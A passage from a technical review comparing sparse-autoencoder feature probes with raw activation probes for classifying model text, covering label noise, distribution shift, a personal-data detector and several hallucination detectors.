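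Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and found very little evidence for it. Other groups have reported better results for SAE probes, and differences in what the studies compared explain much of the disagreement.

### A test on 113 datasets

Each dataset consists of texts labelled with the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, a sentence is grammatical or a message is spam. Kantamneni and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B on every text and saved the last token's activation after layer 20. They trained five kinds of classifier on these raw activations: ordinary logistic regression, logistic regression on the directions of greatest variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Ordinary logistic regression performed best most often.

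Each SAE probe was a logistic regression fitted to the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. These features came from encoding the same activation with a Gemma Scope SAE, which had about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million features in total.

Comparing the two by counting the datasets on which an SAE probe wins ignores the size of the wins and losses. An SAE probe that gains 0.01 on 60 datasets and loses 0.05 on 40 wins more often but lowers the average by 0.014. Anyone who tries several SAE probes on 113 test sets will also see some win by luck, and a developer can benefit from a win only by knowing which probe to choose before seeing the test results.

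So the team imitated what a developer would do, which is to train several classifiers, compare them on validation data and use the winner. They called this the "quiver of arrows". Let $B$ be the five baseline methods, $S$ the SAE probes, and $p^*(M)$ the method in a set $M$ with the highest validation AUROC. The value of having SAE probes is then

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(p^*(B\cup S)\big) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(p^*(B)\big).$$

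If validation picks a baseline either way, $\Delta$ is zero. If it picks an SAE probe that then does worse than the baseline on the test set, $\Delta$ is negative.

This only works if the validation data resemble the test data. When the labels are wrong, the validation labels are wrong too, and under distribution shift the validation texts come from the training distribution. For those two conditions, the team compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe chosen in advance.

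| Condition | What the team varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of balanced data | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Added to the baselines | Validation chose one on 14 of 113 datasets, and average AUROC fell slightly |
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 examples, in 20 steps | Added to the baselines | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples, in 19 steps | Added to the baselines | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
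| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of labels flipped, in 11 steps | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No meaningful average gain at any level |
| Distribution shift | 8 datasets, each with 300 altered test texts | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often generalised worse |

The team selected an SAE probe by validation score on as many as 40 datasets in the harder conditions, so the lack of improvement wasn't because SAE probes went unused. With only a handful of training examples, several methods often reached a perfect validation score, and the team broke ties in favour of SAE probes. The result for these smallest training sets therefore shows that an SAE probe was no better as a default choice, but it is little evidence about whether a developer could have identified the datasets where one would help.

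Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that the test is also biased against SAEs, because adding SAE probes gives more chances for a method to be selected on a lucky validation score. But when they dropped the selection step and compared average test scores, logistic regression was still ahead in every condition. Results on Llama 3.1 8B were similar for few examples, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. Across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer designs gave slightly better probe performance, but the improvement was smaller than the noise. The collection has since been used to benchmark further designs, for instance in *Shaped SAEs* (2026).

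The whole experiment used a single layer, chosen because the raw baselines did best there, which may penalise SAEs. For example, the model might represent a concept with one clean feature at layer 15 but with hundreds of features at layer 20, each weakly related to the concept. A raw probe at layer 20 can add up the weak signals, while an SAE probe with 16 features can't. A fairer test would try every method at several layers and choose by validation performance.

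The objection is reasonable for individual datasets, but I would not expect it to reverse the average.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, compared SAE features from layers 9, 20 and 31 of the same model. Layer 20 usually scored slightly better on their tasks, so it seems a decent layer for SAE features too.

### The withdrawn result on wrong labels

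Subhash and Josh, the paper's two lead authors, had been more optimistic a few months earlier. Their post on more than 60 of the paper's datasets originally had "Absolutely something!" in its title, as the answer to what SAE probing is good for. SAE probes won 27% of the comparisons across training sizes, and 35% of those with fewer than 34 examples. They also lost by the widest margins at small sizes, so their main effect there was to make results more variable.

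The result on wrong labels looked much stronger. With 1,024 training examples and 30% of the labels flipped, SAE probes beat logistic regression on more than 40% of the datasets, and with more labels flipped, on more than 60%. A plausible explanation was that an SAE probe has few inputs, so if one of them is a feature for ungrammatical text, the probe has little else it can use to fit the wrong labels, whereas a raw probe can use thousands of dimensions to memorise them.

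A note at the top of the post now withdraws the general claim. Over the full 113 datasets, the SAE probe no longer had an average advantage when labels were wrong. The post kept 100 features from a dictionary of a million, while the paper kept 128 from about 16,000. The paper also averaged score differences, whereas the post counted wins. Kantamneni and colleagues don't isolate which change mattered, but they report that the SAE probe still scored higher in many individual cases, which fits the idea that a method can win often and still have a poor average.

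SAE probes may still help when a single feature nearly solves the task. In the post, their advantage under wrong labels was greatest on datasets where the task is to detect a particular phrase, such as "living room", and the dictionary often has such a feature for these tasks. Subhash and Josh also found that the existence of such a feature loosely predicted how well SAE probes did at different training sizes. A developer can check for one with little effort before deciding whether to use an SAE probe.

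Randomly flipped labels are also easier to study than the errors people make. (Labels that systematically mix two concepts are a separate problem, discussed with the profession classifier.) One of the datasets, a standard collection of sentences that linguists marked as grammatical or not, contains real labelling errors. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a feature for ungrammatical text often did not match the labels and often seemed to be right. They had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the result differed from the label for 25% of them. An earlier check with human judges had found a 13% mismatch, so some of the models' votes were probably wrong too.

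On the disputed sentences, the single feature agreed with the vote more often than an SAE probe with 128 features did, and that probe did considerably better than the raw one. But all three had about the same accuracy on the full set of sentences, so the single feature must have done worse on the undisputed ones. A raw probe was also enough to discover that some labels were wrong. The sentences labelled grammatical that it most confidently called ungrammatical included "Susan hopes herself to sleep."

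### A feature that only worked in English

The clearest failure under distribution shift involved the phrase "living room". One SAE feature detected it in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the team translated the test sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase. The earlier post reported the same problem with "control group" and attributed it to the SAEs' mostly English training text.

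Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to improve the SAE probes by removing irrelevant features. They took the top eight features for each of three tasks, had one language model describe them and another rank the descriptions by relevance. This is close to the test Marks had proposed, with a language model in place of a person. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on shifted texts by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but didn't help on the third. These gains are small compared with the drop the shift had caused.

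The ranking was also unreliable. For "living room", the lowest-ranked feature had a description about laboratory equipment, yet it scored 0.648 on the French sentences, compared with 0.640 for the top-ranked feature. Either the description was wrong or the French test set contained an accidental cue.

### Last tokens and whole texts

The main experiment used only the last token, while Bricken and colleagues had reported good results after taking each feature's maximum over the whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried the maximum, on a random subset of the datasets. SAE probes beat the raw last-token baseline on 2.2% of these datasets when they used only the last token, and on 19.6% when they used the maximum over all tokens.

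But the SAE probe now had the whole text to work with and the raw probe still had one token. The team therefore added an attention probe on raw activations, which scores a text as

$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(v\cdot h_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q\cdot h_t}}{\sum_r e^{q\cdot h_r}} .$$

Training finds both the vector $q$, which weights each token, and the vector $v$, which scores it. With the attention probe available as a baseline, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. The three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins among the 46 datasets in the paper's results table, so they rest on small counts. On hate speech, a typical case, logistic regression on the last token had an AUROC of 0.722, the best SAE probe 0.788 and the attention probe 0.812.

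The same imbalance affects the most favourable academic result. Gallifant and colleagues detected jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic comments with features from Gemma Scope. They added up each feature's strength over all tokens and then reduced it to a yes or no:

$$b_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_t z_{t,i} > 1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A logistic regression on these values reached a macro F1 above 0.8. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, and macro F1 is its average over the classes. The SAE classifier beat both a probe on raw activations and a classifier based on word counts. But the activation probe used only the last token, so we can't tell how much of the SAE classifier's advantage over that probe came from sparse features and how much came from reading the whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues applied a similar yes-or-no step to their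 own pooled features, performance got worse.

Gallifant and colleagues' results on transfer between languages are harder to dismiss. They trained classifiers on 5% to 100% of a set of toxic comments in five languages. Classifiers trained in the language of the test did best, and those trained on English did moderately worse. The "living room" feature failed much more severely. The classifiers may have transferred better because they could draw on the entire dictionary instead of depending on one feature that happened to be specific to English.

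### One feature against the whole dictionary

*Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1* (Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparison that helps show how much a developer loses by using a single feature. The model it studies predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. Labels are plentiful because the model's tokens are amino acids, and software can label every one as part of a helix, a strand or a loose coil.

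In the trunk, the part of the model that processes the sequence, a probe on the raw activations beat the best single SAE feature by 0.12 to 0.32 in F1, scoring 0.85 against 0.73 for helices and 0.82 against 0.51 for strands. A probe trained on all 2,048 SAE features recovered about 97% of the raw probe's F1, so the SAE had kept nearly all the information, but no single feature held enough of it to match the raw probe. In the module that generates the coordinates, the probe on all features recovered only about 82%, so the SAE had lost more information there.

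An SAE's dictionary can capture a concept even when no single feature detects it well. Suppose a behaviour comes in four equally common kinds, and the SAE has learned a separate feature for each, with no false alarms. The best single feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4. A logistic regression that adds up the four features classifies every example correctly. Real dictionaries are messier, but in the 113-dataset study performance also rose with the number of features on almost every dataset. However, Tillman and Mossing needed only ten features to detect harassment competitively when they had plenty of labels.

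A feature's boundary can also be in the wrong place. Training puts it where it helps to reconstruct activations, which may not match the labelling rules. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) measured the resulting gap on artificial activations built from a known list of features. Supervised probes had a mean F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, and the best SAE design reached about 0.88. Every concept was present by construction, so a missing concept can't explain the SAE's lower score, as it might in a language model. The probes did have up to 2 million labelled activations to learn from, far more than any developer with a new problem would have.

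A high score for a single feature can be misleading. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated the classes in three news datasets with an AUROC of about 0.99. Its automatic description mentioned mathematical and programming notation, but they concluded that it was tracking text length.

Incomplete labels can also distort testing. In the protein study, Jedryszek and colleagues scored the same activations against a curated database that covers only the regions biologists have studied in experiments. The F1 for helices dropped from 0.85 to 0.41 because unlabelled helices counted as false alarms. According to the complete labels, about 90% of the apparent false alarms were helices. A developer who treats unreviewed replies as free of the behaviour will underestimate a detector's precision in the same way.

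### How few examples are enough

Developers usually have few examples of the behaviour but as many ordinary replies as they like. The unbalanced condition in the 113-dataset study changed the proportions rather than adding negatives to a fixed handful of positives, so it doesn't quite match this situation. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested it on two tasks, detecting spam emails from the activations of Gemma 2 9B (1,750 negatives) and detecting dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B (340 negatives). They compared training on all the negatives with training on equal numbers of each class.

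| Task | Positives | Change in AUROC from using all negatives | Change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1 to 10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Dishonest answers | 1 to 10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Spam emails | 50 to 150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | 50 to 150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 1 to 10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 50 to 150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

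These are averages over the five best types of probe. The Fisher discriminant, $w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0)$, suggests why extra negatives help. If activations vary roughly the same way in both classes, ordinary text is enough to estimate $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_W$, and the scarce positives are needed only for $\mu_1$. To stop the negatives from dominating, Tyagi and Heimersheim gave each class the same total weight in the linear and SAE probes, so with 5 positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive counts 350 times as much as a negative.

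The last two rows show that when the test moved from emails to text messages, the extra negatives reduced recall at a low false-positive rate, the measure that matters most for rare behaviours. The test was also favourable, because spam is an easy concept for a language model and the team removed the emails that the model misclassified.

They then had GPT-4o mini write additional spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Multiplying them by 10 or 20 made most probes worse, probably because they began to learn GPT-4o mini's writing style, but SAE probes kept improving. This is only weak evidence that sparse features work better with synthetic data, because it comes from a single task and Bricken and colleagues suspected that their own feature classifiers had overfit to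 synthetic data.

When labels are few, the prompted probes that Tillman and Mossing recommended may work better than either ordinary probes or SAE probes. Their lead over ordinary probes was largest when labels were scarcest, and SAE probes caught up as the number of labels increased. The moderation tests were fairly small, with 149 positive test examples for harassment.

Asking the model whether a passage contained harassment or violence was a strong baseline that needed no labels. Adding labelled examples to the prompt didn't improve the results, and for moderation more examples made them worse, so labels were more useful for training a probe. On movie reviews, SAE probes that took the maximum over all tokens did worse than last-token probes when labels were few. Tillman and Mossing suspected that the last token holds most of the information about sentiment and that the other tokens mainly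 add noise.

### Personal data at Rakuten

The strongest practical result for SAE probes comes from an interpretability company reporting on its own product. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector of personal data for Rakuten, a Japanese technology group. The detector has to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in the English and Japanese messages that users send to Rakuten's AI agents, so that Rakuten can filter them out. Goodfire couldn't train on real messages for privacy reasons, so it trained the detector entirely on synthetic data and used real messages only for the final test.

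Goodfire ran Llama 3.1 8B alongside the main model purely to obtain activations, and trained an SAE with 32,768 features on English and Japanese text. The detector classifies each token separately. Both main probes were nonlinear, with a random forest working best on SAE features and boosted decision trees on raw activations.

| Method | Result that Goodfire reports |
|---|---|
| SAE probe | Best recall of all the probes on real messages; F1 of 96% in the comparison with prompted models |
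| Raw probe | Much larger loss than the SAE probe between synthetic and real messages |
| Attention probes, on raw activations or SAE features | More robust than the raw probe, less so than the SAE probe |
| DeBERTa, a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task | Level with the SAE probe when the exact boundaries had to match; better when half the tokens were enough |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to do the task | F1 of 51% |
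| GPT-5 Mini, prompted | Comparable performance at about 10 times the SAE probe's cost |
| Claude Opus 4.1, prompted | Comparable performance at about 500 times the cost |

The table's evidence for sparse features is that the SAE probe's performance fell less than that of the raw and attention probes when the test moved to real messages. Smith and colleagues found the opposite with new jailbreaks. The rise from 51% to 96% is not evidence for sparse features, because it compares a trained classifier with an untrained prompt. Neither are the savings, which come from running a small model and, as Goodfire notes, apply to raw probes as well.

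Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference. The shift from synthetic to real messages may be larger than those in earlier studies. Its SAE was only eight times as wide as the activation, which may have split concepts into fewer pieces. The task was to label tokens, whereas most earlier work had labelled whole prompts. Much of the text was also in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support. Language seems to matter, because on synthetic test data SAE probes beat raw probes in Japanese and in the mixed setting, but not in English alone.

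Goodfire also mislabelled between 1% and 50% of the personal data in the training set, for instance by marking a name as an address. With these errors, SAE probes generally did better than raw ones, this time in English as well. This result is closer to Subhash and Josh's withdrawn claim than to their later paper, but Goodfire's errors were of a different kind because they confused one type of personal data with another.

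The choice of classifier may have contributed to the SAE probe's advantage. Decision trees split on one input at a time, which suits SAE features better than the coordinates of a raw activation. Goodfire also tried logistic regression and found that trees performed better on raw activations. But if it compared them on synthetic data, the trees may have done better by learning quirks of that data, and a simpler probe might have worked better on real messages. No independent group can check this, because none has access to Rakuten's messages.

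Rakuten deployed the SAE probe, even though the fine-tuned DeBERTa model did at least as well and is considerably smaller. Goodfire argues that a company using probes can add more detectors to the same activations at almost no extra cost, without retraining the existing ones. This argument is stronger for a company with dozens of rules to enforce than for a developer with one known behaviour to detect, and it applies equally to probes on raw activations.

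## Detecting invented facts

Anyone can label personal data, such as a phone number, by reading a message carefully, but labelling an invented citation requires checking something outside the text, because it can look exactly like a real one. Labelling is therefore the part of building a detector for invented facts that takes the most work. Research groups also use the word *hallucination* for several different errors, so a good result on one of them may not carry over to the error a developer wants to catch.

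### Three errors under one name

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) define hallucination in the usual broad way, as plausible-sounding text that is factually wrong, but they train their detector mainly on invented entities, such as names, dates and citations. Other studies label a whole answer to a question as right or wrong. Studies of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from supplied documents, count a claim as a hallucination if the documents contradict it or don't support it, even if it is true.

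Suppose a user gives a model an article about a bridge and asks who designed the bridge. If the model names an engineer who never existed, it has invented an entity. If it names a real engineer who designed a different bridge, the answer is wrong but contains no invented entity. If it adds the bridge's correct length, which the article doesn't mention, that claim is true but unsupported by the article. If the article names the wrong engineer, a model that repeats the mistake is faithful to the article but still wrong.

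A perfect detector for one of these errors would miss some of the others. Obeso and colleagues describe errors like the misattributed bridge as the main gap in their method, because a wrong relation between two real things contains no invented entity to flag.

### Labelling entities with web search

Obeso and colleagues began with 2,280 fact-seeking prompts from LongFact, a public collection, and wrote about ten times as many new ones on specialist topics, famous people, citations and court cases. Every prompt asked for as many specific details as possible, which encourages a model to invent some.

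The model under study wrote a long reply to each prompt. Claude 4 Sonnet then marked the words that made up each entity, searched the web for evidence and labelled the entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The team counted the last two as hallucinations, so a real but obscure person with no trace on the web counts as a hallucination. Earlier pipelines rewrote a reply as a list of separate claims and checked each one, which loses track of the original tokens. Marking entities in place keeps their exact positions, so a probe can score them while the model is still writing.

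A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. The team also planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The pipeline found 729 of them (81%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

Error rates like these should limit how well any detector can score. If $P$ is the share of "hallucinated" labels that are correct and $Q$ is the share of "supported" labels that are wrong, and the errors are random, then a detector that was always right would get

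$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac12\,(1+P-Q) .$$

With the error rates from the Wikipedia test, this is at most about 0.82, however common hallucinations are. The probes scored 0.85 to 0.91 on long replies, so either the pipeline makes fewer mistakes on ordinary replies than on planted errors, or the probes learned to predict some of its mistakes. The second explanation is plausible for obscure entities, which are hard to find on the web and probably also rare in the model's training data.

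### Training a probe on tokens

The probe is a logistic regression that gives each token a probability $p_i$, based on its activation about 95% of the way through the layers. An entity's score is the highest $p_i$ among its tokens. The labels cover whole entities, but the error may be in one token. In "born in 2002", for example, perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, and it makes no sense to punish the probe for a low score on "born". Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two losses:

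$$(1-\omega)\sum_i a_i\,\ell(y_i,p_i) \;+\; \omega\sum_s \ell\big(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\big) .$$

Here $\ell$ is the logistic loss, $s$ runs over the marked entities, and $a_i$ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 elsewhere. The first sum trains the probe on every token. The second trains it to give a high score to at least one token in each invented entity and low scores to all tokens in each supported one. The weight $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe learns first from the many token labels and then mainly from the most informative token in each entity.

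The team also trained a stronger version with LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to the model's layers. Training this "LoRA probe" also changes the model's activations, so it is no longer a linear probe on a fixed model. For the two main models, the team trained both versions on about 25,000 labelled replies.

The three baselines need no labels. Perplexity and entropy measure how uncertain the model was about its next token. Semantic entropy samples several continuations and measures how much their meanings differ. The table gives AUROC and includes the best baseline in each case.

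| Test | Llama 3.1 8B: best baseline | Linear probe | LoRA probe | Llama 3.3 70B: best baseline | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, long replies | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.894 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench, long medical replies | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH, worked solutions | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

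The linear probe has a large advantage on long replies, including medical ones, which were not in the training data. Plain entropy does better than the probe on short answers from the smaller model. A developer who only needs to check one-line trivia answers from a small model may not need labels.

These scores are still too low for automatic blocking. At a threshold that flagged 10% of supported entities in LongFact replies, the 70B model's linear probe found 65% of the hallucinated ones and the LoRA probe 72%. If one entity in ten were hallucinated, fewer than half of the flagged entities would be hallucinations. Obeso and colleagues tried making the 70B model stop and say it didn't know whenever a token's score passed a threshold. The remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers.

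The LoRA probe can also change the replies in unintended ways, because it modifies the model that writes them. The team limited these effects by penalising differences between the modified model's predictions and the original's. With a moderate penalty, the 8B probe had an AUROC of 0.890, and a judge model rated the modified model's replies better than the original's 52.8% of the time. A linear probe avoids this problem because it reads activations without changing the model.

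### Transfer to other tasks and models

Probes trained on short answers don't work well on long replies, which are much more expensive to label. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on short TriviaQA answers scored about 0.10 lower on long replies than probes trained on long replies, however much short data they had. Probes trained on long replies scored less than 0.05 lower on short answers than probes trained on short answers.

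The result on MATH is more surprising, since those solutions contain no names or citations to invent. Obeso and colleagues scored each solution by the probe's highest score on any token, and they suggest that the probe learned a broader signal of correctness. Solution length may explain part of the result, because a longer solution has more tokens that could score high, and models may write longer solutions to problems they get wrong.

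The labels also transfer between models. A LoRA probe in one model usually scored within 0.02 to 0.04 of its normal AUROC on replies written by another model. A probe for Mistral Small 24B did about as well after training on Llama 3.1 8B's labelled replies as after training on Mistral's own. The team has published its datasets, so a developer with a different open model can run the labelled text through it and fit a probe without paying for web searches. In three smaller tests, on Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, LoRA probes reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90 with 2,000 labelled replies each.

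### Linear and nonlinear probes

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) found that linear probes detected hallucinations about as well as small neural networks, which are more flexible classifiers. The paper tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that were quantised, with their weights rounded to 4 bits to fit on a cheap graphics card. On four datasets, the linear probes had an AUROC of 0.904 to 1.000, and the neural networks were always within 0.01 of them.

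That supports starting with a linear probe, but the high scores are weak evidence of how well a probe would catch facts the model itself invents, because the benchmarks supplied both the right and the wrong answers and the model only read them. Each dataset had 400 items, with 80 used for testing, and the reported score is from the layer that did best.

Two of the datasets also look too easy. The synthetic one draws its 400 statements from only 78 facts about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets, so a random split will put many of the same facts in both training and test data. On HaluEval, where probes scored at least 0.997, a simple measure of how widely the first layer spread its attention scored up to 0.941. Aiersilan attributes this to attention settling on supporting passages in the prompt. But the first layer has done almost no processing, so a surface difference between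 right and wrong answers, such as their length, seems at least as likely an explanation. Probes scored 0.904 to 0.925 on TruthfulQA, which is probably the most informative of the four datasets because its wrong answers imitate common misconceptions.

Detectors based on sampling scored close to 0.5 throughout, but the test made this almost inevitable. These detectors measure how uncertain the model is about a question, so they give the same score to the right and wrong answers paired with each question. Aiersilan acknowledges this and does not treat the result as a general weakness of sampling.

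### Features for known and unknown names

SAEs can be used to look for features that show whether the model has any facts to recall, rather than whether a statement is false. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found such features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using the public Gemma Scope SAEs.

They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked the models for attributes such as a player's birthplace. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The team discarded the rest. They then recorded which SAE features were active on the last token of each name and gave every feature a score:

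$$s_i^{\text{unknown}} = f_i^{\text{unknown}} - f_i^{\text{known}} ,$$

where $f_i$ is the share of entities in the group on which feature $i$ is active. They calculated this separately for the four types of entity, kept each feature's lowest score, and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. A feature that only worked for songs would therefore lose. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. The feature for known entities came from the same procedure with the sign reversed.

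The top-scoring features respond to whether an entity is known or unknown, across very different subjects. The known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The best of these features were in the middle layers.

To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities. They added a feature's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's instruction. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the model refuse almost every question, and could also make it refuse to discuss a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction slightly reduced refusals, and in one example the model described a player who doesn't exist. Removing the unknown-entity direction from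 the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The strength was roughly twice the length of a typical activation in those layers. Ten random features added at the same strength served as a control. Adding the unknown-entity direction also reduced attention to the name in later parts of the model, including the parts that normally retrieve facts about it. This reduction is a likely mechanism for the effect.

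Galeone and colleagues had tried a difference in means in the same model, and it made refusals rarer. The SAE feature changed the refusal rate in the intended direction, but the two experiments used different prompts and settings, so we can't conclude that the SAE was the reason for the better result.

The unknown-entity feature doesn't detect hallucinations by itself, because it is active when the model fails to recognise a name, and the model may then correctly refuse to answer. So Ferrando and colleagues ran a second search for features that distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model, they ranked features by how much their average strength just before the answer differed between right and wrong answers, relative to how much the strength varied. The top-ranked feature is also active on ordinary sentences about undisclosed or unknown information,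 such as a fire whose cause is under investigation. It detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73.

### RAGLens

*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGLens, which combines many features to detect claims that a supplied document doesn't support. RAGLens works in four steps.

1. Run the model on the question, the documents and the reply, and encode the activation of every reply token with an SAE.
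2. Keep each feature's maximum over the reply.
3. Rank the features by mutual information with the labels, which measures how much a feature's value reduces uncertainty about the label, and keep the top 1,000.
4. Fit a generalised additive model, which learns a separate curve $f_j$ for each feature and adds up the results:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(m_j) .$$

Here $m_j$ is the maximum from the second step. If the curves were straight lines, this would be a standard logistic SAE probe. Curves allow a feature to have an effect only above a certain strength, for example, and they outperformed logistic regression in the team's tests.

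Xiong and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for using the maximum. Suppose a feature is active on a share $p_1$ of tokens in hallucinated replies and $p_0$ in faithful ones, independently at each token and so rarely that most replies never activate it. If $\bar p$ is the average of the two shares, $T$ the number of tokens and $\pi$ the share of replies with hallucinations, the maximum carries about

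$$\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{2\ln 2}\cdot\frac{T\,(p_1-p_0)^2}{\bar p}$$

bits of information about the label. Longer replies help, since they give the feature more chances to appear. But the amount is small. With 200 tokens, equal classes, and a feature active on 6 tokens in 10,000 in hallucinated replies and 2 in 10,000 in faithful ones, it comes to about 0.014 bits, while the label contains 1 bit. A detector built from features this rare needs a lot of them.

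The main tests used Llama 2 models' replies, which people had checked against the documents. SAPLMA, in the table, is an earlier method that trains a classifier on raw activations.

| Test set and model | SAPLMA | Best competing detector | RAGLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama 2 7B | 0.711 | 0.746 | 0.841 |
| Dolly, Llama 2 7B | 0.650 | 0.795 | 0.876 |
| RAGTruth, Llama 2 13B | 0.803 | 0.850 | 0.896 |
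| Dolly, Llama 2 13B | 0.709 | 0.842 | 0.857 |

These AUROC figures compare complete methods. The detectors differ in their classifiers and in how they combine tokens, so the table can't show how much RAGLens gains from sparse features.

Detectors transferred unevenly between datasets, even though every dataset used the same definition of an error. With Llama 2 7B, a detector trained on RAGTruth, which covers summaries, questions and descriptions of data, scored 0.80 on a set of news summaries called AggreFact and 0.76 on meeting summaries. A detector trained on AggreFact scored only 0.53 on RAGTruth, barely better than guessing.

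### HalluSAE

In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) target wrong answers to factual questions in Gemma 2 9B. They describe a hallucination as a "phase transition" in the model's activations, by analogy with physics, but the procedure can be described without it.

The first stage chooses layers. At each layer, the method measures the squared distance between a reply's SAE features and the average for correct answers, then compares the distances for hallucinated and correct answers. The difference began to grow steadily at layer 23 and peaked at layer 35, so the team used the 13 layers from 23 to 35. Activations tend to get larger with depth, which alone may make the squared distance grow.

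The second stage chooses features. For feature $i$, with strength $z_i$ and direction $d_i$, it computes

$$C_i = z_i\; d_i\cdot(u_{\text{wrong}}-u_{\text{correct}}) ,$$

where $u$ is the vector that the model's output layer uses to score a token. A positive value means that the feature directly favours the wrong answer over the correct one. The formula ignores anything the feature does by way of later layers. Chen and colleagues kept the 100 features with the largest values and, in the third stage, trained a logistic regression on their strengths.

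HalluSAE had an AUROC of 0.929 on HaluEval and 0.804 on TriviaQA, which was used only for testing. The choice of features mattered far more than the choice of layers. Selecting features from all 42 layers gave 0.91 on HaluEval and 0.79 on TriviaQA. The exact figures need some caution because the paper gives the TriviaQA score as 0.804 in the main results and 0.840 in an appendix, and the size of the training set as both 1,440 and 1,260 examples.

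### Labels in both approaches

RAGLens and HalluSAE use labels twice, first to choose features and then to train a classifier. HalluSAE needs more than a yes-or-no label for each answer, because its second stage compares the wrong token with the correct one.

| Detector | What a positive label means | Who or what supplied it | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes of Obeso and colleagues | Web search did not support the entity | Claude 4 Sonnet | About 25,000 replies; 2,000 in the smaller tests |
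| Single feature of Ferrando and colleagues | The answer about a film, song or city was wrong | Automatic comparison with Wikidata | Half of their question set |
| RAGLens | The reply contradicts or goes beyond the documents | People | Training part of RAGTruth, which has nearly 18,000 replies |
| HalluSAE | The answer to a factual question was wrong | GPT-4o, then people | 1,260 or 1,440 answers |

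The feature that Ferrando and colleagues found required the least labelling work because a database already contained the answers. A developer can label training data for a probe in the same way.

### Raw activations against sparse features

An experiment in the RAGLens study comes closest to a fair comparison of SAE features and raw activations. Xiong and colleagues replaced the SAE features with the raw activations of Llama 2 7B and left the feature selection and the classifier unchanged. The two performed about equally with many dimensions, but raw activations got worse faster as the number of dimensions fell, especially on AggreFact and the meeting summaries. The study plots these results as curves and doesn't give the numerical scores.

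This fits the earlier finding by Kantamneni and colleagues that SAE probes add little on average to good raw baselines. The SAE's advantage with few dimensions is harder to interpret, because the raw version had to choose individual coordinates of the activation. The experiment didn't include a linear probe on all 4,096 coordinates, which combines them into a single number and so is at least as compact as one SAE feature.

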